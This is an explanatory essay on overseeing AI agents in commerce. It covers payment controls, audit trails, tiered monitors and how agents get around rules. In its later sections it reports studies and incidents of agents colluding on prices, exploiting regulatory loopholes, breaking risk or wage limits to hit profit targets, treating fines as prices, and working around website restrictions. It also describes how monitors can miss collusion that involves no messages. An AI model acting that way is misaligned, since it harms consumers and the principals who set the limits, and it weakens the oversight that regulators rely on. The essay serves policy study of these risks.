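A principal can enforce a spending cap on its own agent, but someone else has to enforce rules that protect other people, such as a ban on unregistered agents. Governments often give this job to intermediaries, because a few firms handle payments for huge numbers of buyers. If a million agents pay through five companies, a regulator can supervise the five. The approach fails if the companies can't recognise violations or if agents can easily pay some other way. The evidence on how well it works comes from campaigns against human sellers of spam-advertised drugs, gambling and payday loans.

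### Where someone can stop a card payment

Suppose the runner's agent buys the $92 trail shoes by card.

1. **The credential.** A payment company gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number. The company can refuse to issue it, or cancel it later without replacing the card.
2. **The shop.** The shop can block an agent it does not recognise or reject the order.
3. **The shop's bank.** This bank checked who owns the shop before opening its account, so it can trace the money to a person. It can also close the account.
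4. **The network and the runner's bank.** The card network passes the request to the runner's bank, which approves or declines it within seconds. Both see the shop, its line of business and the amount.
5. **The dispute.** The runner can usually contest the charge for up to 120 days, and the network can take the money back from the shop's bank.

The network's checks, like the runner's own limits, would miss shoes in the wrong size, and the runner's right to a refund is less clear than after a theft. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, but if the runner told an agent to buy shoes, the purchase is probably authorised, even if it is a mistake.

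### What remains when the agent pays in stablecoins

Most of these controls disappear if the agent pays 30 cents for weather data through x402. An agent that uses a bank must get through account opening, identity checks and screening for money laundering, as Gong points out, whereas software can use a blockchain wallet without a bank account. The seller can still turn the agent away. Many sellers rely on a "facilitator", a company that checks the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain. A facilitator can refuse addresses on a sanctions list, but a seller that dislikes the screening can switch facilitators or check and submit payments itself.

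Nobody can dispute the payment afterwards, so a refund depends on the seller's goodwill. Anyone can trace the 30 cents between addresses on the public blockchain, but the addresses aren't labeled with names.

The company that issues the stablecoin has the most power left. Circle, which issues the coin most common on x402, can blocklist an address, which stops its coins there from moving. In August 2022 it froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, after the US government sanctioned it. A freeze works only if the issuer acts before the coins move, but an agent can empty a wallet in seconds, and an issuer usually waits for an official request. Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer to freeze them. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, mostly in ether, which no company can freeze.

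The last control is at the exchanges that convert between tokens and bank money, where most rich countries require identity checks. The runner probably bought the stablecoins at an exchange, and the data seller needs dollars to pay its staff. But an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on computing power never has to use an exchange, so this control weakens as agents become able to buy more things with tokens.

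### The networks' rules for agents

Card networks are trying to make agents recognisable. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an approved agent signs each request to a shop with a cryptographic key. The shop uses the matching public key to confirm that Visa has approved the agent and to see whether it intends to browse or buy. Each signature works for one shop and expires quickly, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register before they transact and gives them tokens that mark a payment as an agent's. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also working on a common "know your agent" framework, according to 蕃新聞's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a Taiwanese news digest.

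Checkout protocols govern how orders are handled. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, the agent submits an order and the shop decides whether to accept it. Stripe's version of the protocol's payment token works at only one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, from January 2026, also leaves the shop as the legal seller.

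These rules mainly establish who is paying and whether they have permission, which the companies need to know to control fraud. Like spending limits, the rules do little for people outside the deal. A network earns a fee on every sale, so it has good reason to stop fraud but little reason to stop harm to outsiders unless a government requires it.

India could enforce such requirements through a single organisation. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, an instant payment system that handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026 (Seth, 2026, *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*). NPCI's proposed Unified Agent Protocol would register agents, verify them and set the limits of their authority. NPCI planned to launch it on 10 September but told the industry the evening before that the launch was on hold (Business Standard, 2026, *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on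 hold as NPCI builds safeguards*). NPCI needs clearance from India's central bank and expected to spend a few more months working on user protection and liability.

The protocol would probably build on a feature that lets customers set aside money for several later payments. Banks currently cap the amount at about $105 and the period at 90 days, though NPCI may change these limits for agents (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). Agents can already pay through UPI under private rules. In June, Pine Labs, an Indian payments company, launched a protocol that lets an agent choose, negotiate and pay alone after the customer authorises it once. Its first user was a platform where agents buy gold at a target price (ANI, *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions*, 2026).

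### Amazon against Perplexity

Shops can enforce rules too, and Amazon has gone to court to keep an agent out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant shops for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that the assistant did not identify itself and that Perplexity had refused to stop it.

On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the district court's view that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

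The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under a US anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's machine (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. A California computer-crime claim failed for the same reason. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but in the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

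Amazon can still use contracts and technical blocks. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their decision to this law and these facts, and did not rule on claims such as negligence. In a footnote, they confirmed that Amazon may regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects customers, who may now be the ones Amazon can sue. If websites use contracts this way, people who send an agent shopping could break rules they never read.

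On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

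Those are reasonable security concerns, but Amazon also competes with the agents it excludes. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a tool that buys from other companies' websites. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants people to see its advertisements and sponsored results. A shop that runs its own agent and decides which others may enter can present a commercial choice as a safety rule. Senator Warner's bill would reduce this conflict of interest by making the largest platforms admit registered agents.

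### What happened when spammers and casinos lost their banks

The best evidence for enforcement through payments comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and traced everything a seller needed to make a sale, including the domain name, web hosting and bank. They attempted 120 purchases, 76 of which were authorised, and used the card records to identify the sellers' banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software in the study. A spammer can replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a new merchant account can take weeks and requires a bank willing to take the risk.

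Brand owners then began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which can fine a seller's bank. Damon McCoy and colleagues followed the results over two years in *Priceless* (2012). Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, and many lost the ability to take cards. Some online pharmacies kept going by finding new banks, and sellers began to screen out orders that looked like tests. The campaign shows that cutting off payment can seriously damage an illegal trade when somebody keeps looking for the new accounts. But it depended on customers who wanted to pay by card, and an agent that buys data from another agent isn't tied to cards.

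The United States tried the same approach against online gambling in 2006. A law barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful bets, and later regulations required card networks and banks to have procedures for blocking those payments. PartyGaming, which earned about three quarters of its revenue in the United States, announced that it would leave the market, and its shares fell by 58% in a day. Other companies stayed, and in April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery. The payment rules drove out cautious companies quickly, but it took criminal charges to remove the rest.

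The rules also led banks to block lawful payments. A bank that wrongly allowed a bet could get into trouble, while the law protected a bank that blocked a payment it reasonably believed to be illegal. Some banks declined every payment with the card networks' gambling code, including purchases of state lottery tickets, until the networks introduced separate codes. Banks would have a similar incentive to block lawful payments if they were liable for rogue agents but not for turning away honest ones.

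### Operation Choke Point and the power to exclude

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants, and issued more than 50 subpoenas. In one case, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina let a payment company move about $2.4 billion through its accounts, much of it for internet payday lenders, and earned about $850,000 in fees. Prosecutors alleged that the bank ignored signs of fraud, such as large numbers of reversed payments. It settled for $1.2 million.

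The operation became notorious for its effect on lawful businesses. A bank regulator, the FDIC, had published a list of about 30 "high-risk" types of merchant, including payday lenders, ammunition sellers and coin dealers. Businesses of these types complained that banks were closing their accounts. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that some of its staff had discouraged banks from serving payday lenders.

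If a merchant earns a bank $5,000 a year and answering one subpoena costs $20,000, the bank does better to drop the merchant than to find out whether it is honest. The same incentive could lead banks to refuse every business run by agents. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting standards for conduct, such as a limit on the share of an agent's payments that customers reverse, instead of naming suspect categories of business. They could also require a bank that drops a customer to give a reason and allow an appeal.

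Private companies can exclude people without any government order, and it may be hard to find out who decided. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, citing pressure from payment companies. Mastercard denied that it had required restrictions on any game. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule. A developer whose lawful game was removed or hidden had nobody obvious to appeal to. A small company whose agent lost its approval would have the same problem.

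Networks could also favour agents that bring them business. An agent that always looks for the cheapest way to pay might choose a bank transfer over a card, which would give a card network a reason to delay approving the agent. This is a prediction, but the Justice Department has already alleged similar conduct. In September 2024 it accused Visa, which handles more than 60% of US debit-card payments, of using its position to penalise merchants and banks that turned to rivals. Visa denies the accusation.

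### Limiting agents' access to money

Hadfield and colleagues worry less about bad purchases than about agents that accumulate wealth, for a criminal or for themselves, faster than regulators can respond. They observe that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay and do not address this danger. One solution they consider is to make agents pass thorough compliance checks before transacting, restrict which transactions they can make, and agree on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

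They also doubt that strict limits would work well alone. An agent that cannot use a bank may turn to cryptocurrency, where it can earn money informally and store it in hidden wallets. Extending identity checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to apply uniformly. They suggest that AI companies instead train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them otherwise.

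Unlike a rule for banks, training still applies where no bank is involved, but it is weakest in the cases that worry Hadfield and colleagues most. A criminal can give the explicit instruction that the rule allows, or retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule. An agent that pursues money against its developer's wishes has already departed from its training and may ignore this rule too. The rule would be more useful for ordinary agents that start using cryptocurrency because it is convenient.

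The two versions of the rule would also affect x402 very differently. A ban on unregulated currencies would still let an agent buy weather data with a stablecoin from a licensed issuer, which could freeze the coins. A ban on using any cryptocurrency without explicit permission would require someone to authorise those payments, although a single instruction with a spending limit could cover thousands of them.

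## What records would supervisors need to see what agents do?

Payment companies can see who paid whom and how much, but they usually can't see what an agent promised, what it had permission to do or which other agents it hired. To investigate a bad deal or a crash, a supervisor needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record they can use to reconstruct a transaction. Audit trails for whole markets of AI agents are still a proposal. The closest precedent is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for US shares and options.

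### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The flash crash of May 2010 lasted minutes, but dozens of regulators needed four months to work out what high-frequency traders had done that day. Thomases writes in *A Step in the Right Direction* that they had to compare separate records from each exchange, which were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed a single trail of records in the month of the crash and adopted the rule in 2012.

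Under that rule, exchanges and brokers report every step of an order, including its origin and any routing, change, cancellation or trade. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* explains that each broker and exchange has one identifier across all markets. Every firm that handles an order gives it a number, and the CAT links these numbers into a chain. Cancelled orders matter because manipulators sometimes place orders they intend to cancel, to create a false impression of demand. An older system that regulators still use misses these orders because it shows only completed trades.

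The CAT began operating in 2020, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal. The cost and volume figures below come from the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) and Judge Brasher's opinion (2025) in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

| | Expected in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
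| Cost to build | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Yearly running cost | $36.5–55 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget, $156 million in the 2026 budget |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |

Even at the 2025 budget, the central database cost only about $1.60 per million records. At that price, storing ten records for each of the 165 million payments made so far through x402 would cost about $2,700. A new system would cost far more per record because it would spread its fixed costs over less data, and the $1.60 excludes what brokers spend on reporting. Even so, storage is a smaller obstacle than getting every firm to report in the same format and agreeing on who pays.

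In July 2025, Brasher's court threw out the SEC's funding plan for the CAT because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share of the cost to brokers, and had relied on its 2016 cost estimates. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC also cut costs by reducing how much data the CAT keeps and processes, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). A brief published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) challenges the new funding plan, arguing that it raises questions under the constitutional rule that Congress must approve public spending.

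On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the SEC also wants to cut annual costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

In the April concept release, the SEC also asked which regulatory tasks require the CAT and whether to replace it. Regulators planning an audit trail for agents should determine which tasks require one before they build it.

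### Europe's version

EU firms report their completed trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report has 65 fields, which identify the buyer, the seller and the person or algorithm that made the decision. Exchanges and trading firms keep records of orders for five years and give them to regulators on request. European regulators therefore receive identities automatically but have to ask for the history of an order. American regulators receive order histories automatically through the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but have had to ask for customers' names since the SEC removed them from it.

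The two systems also differ on clocks. The EU requires high-frequency traders to keep theirs within 100 microseconds of standard time, while the SEC's new proposal would allow 50 milliseconds for most clocks, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another 50 milliseconds slow, they disagree by a tenth of a second. Software can take many actions in that time, so timestamps may put events in the wrong order. Linking each record to the one before it avoids this problem, because a reply can't come before the offer it answers.

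### Tracing a box of warm fish

Suppose a restaurant's agent orders 30 kg of salmon from a broker, to arrive by noon at no more than 2°C. The broker's agent finds the fish and hires a courier to deliver it. The fish arrives on time but at 11°C, and the restaurant has to throw it away. The records might look like this:

| Field | Record 1: the order | Record 2: the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | R-17 and B-52 | B-52 and C-08 |
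| Principals | Restaurant and broker | Broker and courier company |
| Buyer's delegated authority | Up to $800 for fish, chilled to 2°C | Up to $100 per delivery |
| Offer | 30 kg of salmon by noon, at most 2°C, for $600 | Deliver 30 kg of salmon by noon for $60 |
| Acceptance | Signed by B-52 | Signed by C-08 |
| Payment | $600 on delivery | $60 in advance |
| Time of acceptance | 06:14:02 | 06:14:05 |
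| Previous step | Restaurant's instruction | Record 1 |

1. Record 1 shows that the broker accepted the temperature limit, so the restaurant can claim its $600 from the broker.
2. An investigator then looks for records that name Record 1 as their previous step and finds Record 2.
3. Record 2 does not mention temperature. The broker's agent dropped the condition, so the broker probably has to bear the loss. If the condition were there, the broker could try to recover the money from the courier.

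The second step requires a searchable index, because links that point backwards do not show what happened next. Without an index, the restaurant can still claim against the broker, but a supervisor investigating hundreds of spoiled deliveries could not easily tell whether they shared a courier.

These fields also don't show why the broker's agent dropped the condition. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues list possible causes of an agent's misconduct, including a fault in the underlying model, bad input data and an attack by another agent. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the model's version and everything the agent read before it acted, a much larger and more intrusive record. Longer chains of agents add what Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands" in their paper on safety. If ten agents each make a small and reasonable change to an order, nobody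 may be clearly responsible for the result, even if the record is perfect.

### Logs that reveal changes

After the complaint, the broker might be tempted to add "at most 2°C" to Record 2 and blame the courier. A hash-chained log makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, the same tool as in Hashcash, to give every entry a short fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

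*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the entry, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. If Record 2 is the second of 1,000 entries in the broker's log, changing it changes its fingerprint and the 998 that follow. Anyone who kept the old final fingerprint can see that the log no longer matches it.

The broker could recalculate all 999 fingerprints in a moment, so the method works only if an outsider holds a copy of one. If the broker sends its latest fingerprint to a registry every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries it has made since it last sent one. The registry does not need to see the entries.

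A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or reveal a deal that nobody logged. If the courier's thermometer is broken and records 2°C, the log will preserve the wrong number. A second, independent record helps with both problems, unless both sides agree to record the same lie. The restaurant can check the fish's temperature at the door, and the courier's log can expose a delivery that the broker left out. The CAT similarly collects data from both exchanges and brokers.

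### Three tiers of oversight

Nobody can read billions of records, so *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) proposes two automated tiers below the human reviewers. The first enforces simple rules and flags anything that suggests fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole system. The second can place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence, and only the hardest cases reach a person.

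The difficulty is that even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. If a fraction *p* of transactions break the rules, and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of honest ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose agents make 100 million transactions a day, and the monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest transactions.

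| Violations | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | About 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |

In the first case, spending 15 minutes on each alarm would take about 3,400 people working eight-hour days. If the second tier dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 14,400 cases remain, which a large but feasible office of 450 people could review. However, the second tier will do much worse if it runs on a similar model and makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second tier freezes every flagged transaction while it investigates, it delays about 100,000 honest deals a day.

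Supervisors can reduce their workload by looking for repeated alarms about the same principal. An honest agent that makes 1,000 transactions will trigger one false alarm on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance that it triggers ten or more is about one in nine million. But an honest agent with unusual habits, such as one that buys for a hospital at 3 a.m., may trigger the same false alarm every night, so a person should still check before closing an account.

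### Looking for collusion in prices

Some misconduct leaves nothing suspicious in any single record. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate. In each round, they received only the previous round's prices, and each chose one of 15 prices. They learned by trial and error which choices earned the most.

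Calvano and colleagues measured the result with

Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive)

where π is average profit. The measure is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they charge what a single monopolist would. It typically came out between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out whether the algorithms were colluding or had just failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other responded with a cut of its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to their high prices. The threat of such retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, and a search of the sellers' messages would find nothing because there were none.

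Language models need far fewer rounds to learn this than those algorithms, which needed hundreds of thousands. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in a similar market. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The instructions never mentioned collusion, but prices were higher when the model was told not to undermine profitability than when it was reminded that undercutting a rival usually wins sales. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a market with two sellers is especially favourable to collusion, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

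Newer models sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to its competitors to arrange common prices. A monitor that reads messages could detect this, but it would miss the sellers studied by Fish and colleagues, which did not message each other.

Supervisors therefore also need to study outcomes. They can check whether prices stay high when costs fall, or whether rivals quickly retaliate against every price cut. Stephanie Assad and colleagues did a similar study of German petrol stations. They had no list of stations that used pricing algorithms, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted an algorithm. Records of which model each agent runs on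 would make such studies much easier. A supervisor with access to the agents could also repeat Calvano and colleagues' test by running copies in a simulated market and forcing one to cut its price.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because they may reflect high costs or strong demand. US competition law generally punishes agreements, and sellers that learn to match each other's prices without communicating may not have made one. A supervisor who has only price data may find it easier to change the market's rules than to win a case. For example, the supervisor could limit how often sellers can change their prices.

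### Privacy and the danger of one large database

A complete record of what agents buy would reveal people's illnesses, travel and politics. The CAT has faced privacy objections for years. Randall quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, who called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC stopped collecting Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in 2025, and in January 2026 it made the change permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the older data. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers, but they have to ask the broker for the customer's name. An audit trail for agents could start with the same arrangement, except that a registry would hold the names.

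Zero-knowledge proofs could hide more, because they prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its total budget, which a seller might use to raise the price. The restaurant's agent could likewise prove that $600 was within its authority without revealing that the limit was $800. But a proof about a thermometer reading, like a hash chain, does not show that the thermometer worked.

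Tomašev and colleagues also want proofs that observers cannot link to one another. Like pairwise identifiers, such proofs would hide repeated misconduct and collusion unless a supervisor could recover the links with a court order.

Regulators could also avoid a central database by leaving full records with the firms that make them, but scattered records made the flash crash slow to reconstruct. As a compromise, regulators could require every firm to use the same format and send the supervisor only digital fingerprints of its records and a few basic fields. The supervisor could then request the full records for a particular deal and check that nobody had altered them. A thief who broke into the central system would learn much less, although the full records would still be exposed to break-ins at each firm.

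### Model deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues propose a lighter option, the model deployment card. AI companies would publish one after each financial quarter to report how their models behave in real use. The cards could include how often models cheat or oversell, how many attempts to bypass their safeguards succeed, and how often agents inside the company try to escape its controls or collude. Companies could share some of this information only with auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think most of the data already exists, so the cards would be cheap to produce, and that if one company published them, others could feel pressure to do the same.

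A card could help a supervisor decide where to look, for example by showing that collusion attempts had doubled since a new model came out. It would not help the restaurant recover its $600, and a quarterly report would arrive too late to stop a crash. Companies would also be reporting on themselves, and one that searched hard for misconduct would look worse than one that barely searched. The cards would therefore need common definitions and outside checks. They would need to report rates as well as totals, since 500 collusion attempts in a million negotiations are far more worrying than 500 in a billion. Developers of open-weight models could not fill in most of the card, because they do not see what people do with a model after downloading it.

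## How would capable agents get around the rules?

An agent may obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, in which case even complete records would show no violation. One way to do this is regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring or relocating an activity so that a rule no longer applies. Companies have always done this, but each scheme took expensive advisers a long time to design. Agents could look for a way around every rule a company faces, and search again whenever a rule changes.

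### Five ways out of a rule

| What changes | Example | Measures most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Two agents swap data and report no sale | Taxes on trades, and money that buys only certain goods |
| The size | One large buyer becomes a hundred small ones | Exemptions, free allowances, equal budgets and votes |
| The boundary of the firm | A platform buys its suppliers, whose agents then stop invoicing each other | Sales taxes, and records of deals between firms |
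| The place | A data service moves to another country | Licences, and taxes based on where a computer is |
| The agent | A registered agent passes work to an unregistered one | Registration, payment-network rules and safety training |

Investors used several of these routes to avoid the French and Italian taxes on shares. A rule is harder to escape when it depends on something difficult to change. For example, a hotel can't move abroad. A threshold that counts all of a principal's agents together removes the gain from splitting. Relabelling is the hardest to prevent because every rule has to define what it covers.

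Some laws already forbid splitting. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, notes that this ban matters for agents that move money. But the crime depends on a person's purpose, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts cannot straightforwardly apply ideas such as intent to AI systems. Adding up a principal's payments over a day avoids the need to establish intent.

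### Who wanted the rule broken?

Suppose a town lets each tour company book at most ten hotel rooms for a festival weekend. One company tells its agent to book thirty under invented names. This is ordinary fraud, and the company is as responsible as if it had told an employee to do it.

Another company asks its agent for as many beds as the law allows, and the agent notices that the limit does not cover holiday flats. Nobody has broken the rule, so the town has to rewrite it to include them.

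A third company tells its agent to respect the limit but also to find beds for 60 guests, and the agent books 30 rooms. The company wanted its agent to follow the rule. It needs a more reliable agent or a more realistic target, and liability would give it a reason to make either change.

### How well AI finds loopholes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models on 36 known US tax schemes. A tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each one, and such experts often charge more than $1,000 an hour. The models had to design a scheme from the relevant laws, the client's circumstances and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to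 what current models can do.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of rules. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and added 40 invented rule systems. Without being asked to look for loopholes, a language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to raise its score. Training rewarded the plans that scored well, and after each success the researchers added a rule against that plan.

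The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. With drug patents, it first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that bills now before Congress would close.

Training mattered less than this suggests. With the same number of attempts, the untrained model found 54% of the real loopholes, and in the fictional worlds it beat the trained model by 61% to 52%. The model may also have memorized some real loopholes from news reports. But if an ordinary model can already find so many loopholes, a firm doesn't need to train one specially for the task.

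The usual safeguards did little to stop this. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When the trained models reviewed their own exploits, they flagged only 37% on average. Multiplying the simulated penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. Another language model judged what each plan would achieve in these simulations, so the results do not show how many would work in practice.

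### When agents break rules to meet a target

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models 828 economic decisions, such as setting a wage or choosing the size of a trade. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the decisions they acted on. When nobody asked for a violation and the agent had only a goal to pursue, the rates were still 10% to 30%.

One test limited how much of a risky asset an agent was allowed to hold. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the limit, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they were given only a profit target. This may be because a request to break a limit draws attention to it.

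Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, raising the agents' targets every ten periods. In the investment task, no model broke the limit in the first ten periods. Once the target was too high to reach lawfully, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The rate stayed at zero in matched runs where the target did not change. In a hiring task whose final target was below the minimum wage, five of the eight models paid illegal wages. A supervisor who waits for violations to rise gradually would miss a sudden change like this. The simplest precaution is for principals not to set targets that agents can't reach lawfully.

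How a company words a rule also matters. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a supplier of printer toner under an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always complied. When the prompt also said audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Its compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely.

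The agent was treating the fine as a price. A Pigouvian tax is meant to work that way, because anyone willing to pay it may go ahead, but a ban has failed if agents treat its penalty like this. A government that wants an outright ban should therefore avoid penalties that look like a modest fee.

Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance between 43.5% and 89.5%, but models broke the law less often than those figures imply. One version of the prompt described the regulation as "not mandatory", and another mentioned a regulation without saying what it required. Choosing the cheaper supplier was not clearly a violation in either case.

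More capable agents may comply more when violations reliably cost money. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models ran simulated shops that faced heavy fines for trading without approval. Weaker models did badly partly because of violations. This is encouraging, but it does not show what the stronger models would do if they could break the rules without being fined.

Similar behaviour occurs outside simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

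### Written bans and enforced sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with actual enforcement. In each run, two agents, each representing a firm, chose how much of two products to make. More output lowered the price, so both firms could profit by dividing the market, each making mostly one product. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past prices and quantities.

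The market had three versions, each run 90 times. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions prohibited collusion and warned them that they might be monitored. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

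| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.0 |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and one model colluded more with it than without it. The companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), attributes the difference to an "or else": a norm states what agents should do, while a rule also specifies what happens if they don't. For sanctions to deter a firm that cares only about profit, it is enough that

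*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 and leads to a sanction a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least $1,200.

The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to enforcement, but it probably overstates how well this system works. The program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score measured the same two things. Agents could therefore improve their scores by avoiding what the program fined, without necessarily making buyers better off. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves probably caused part of that fall. Agents under enforcement also received regular notices advising them to diversify, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. Bracale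 Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms is narrow.

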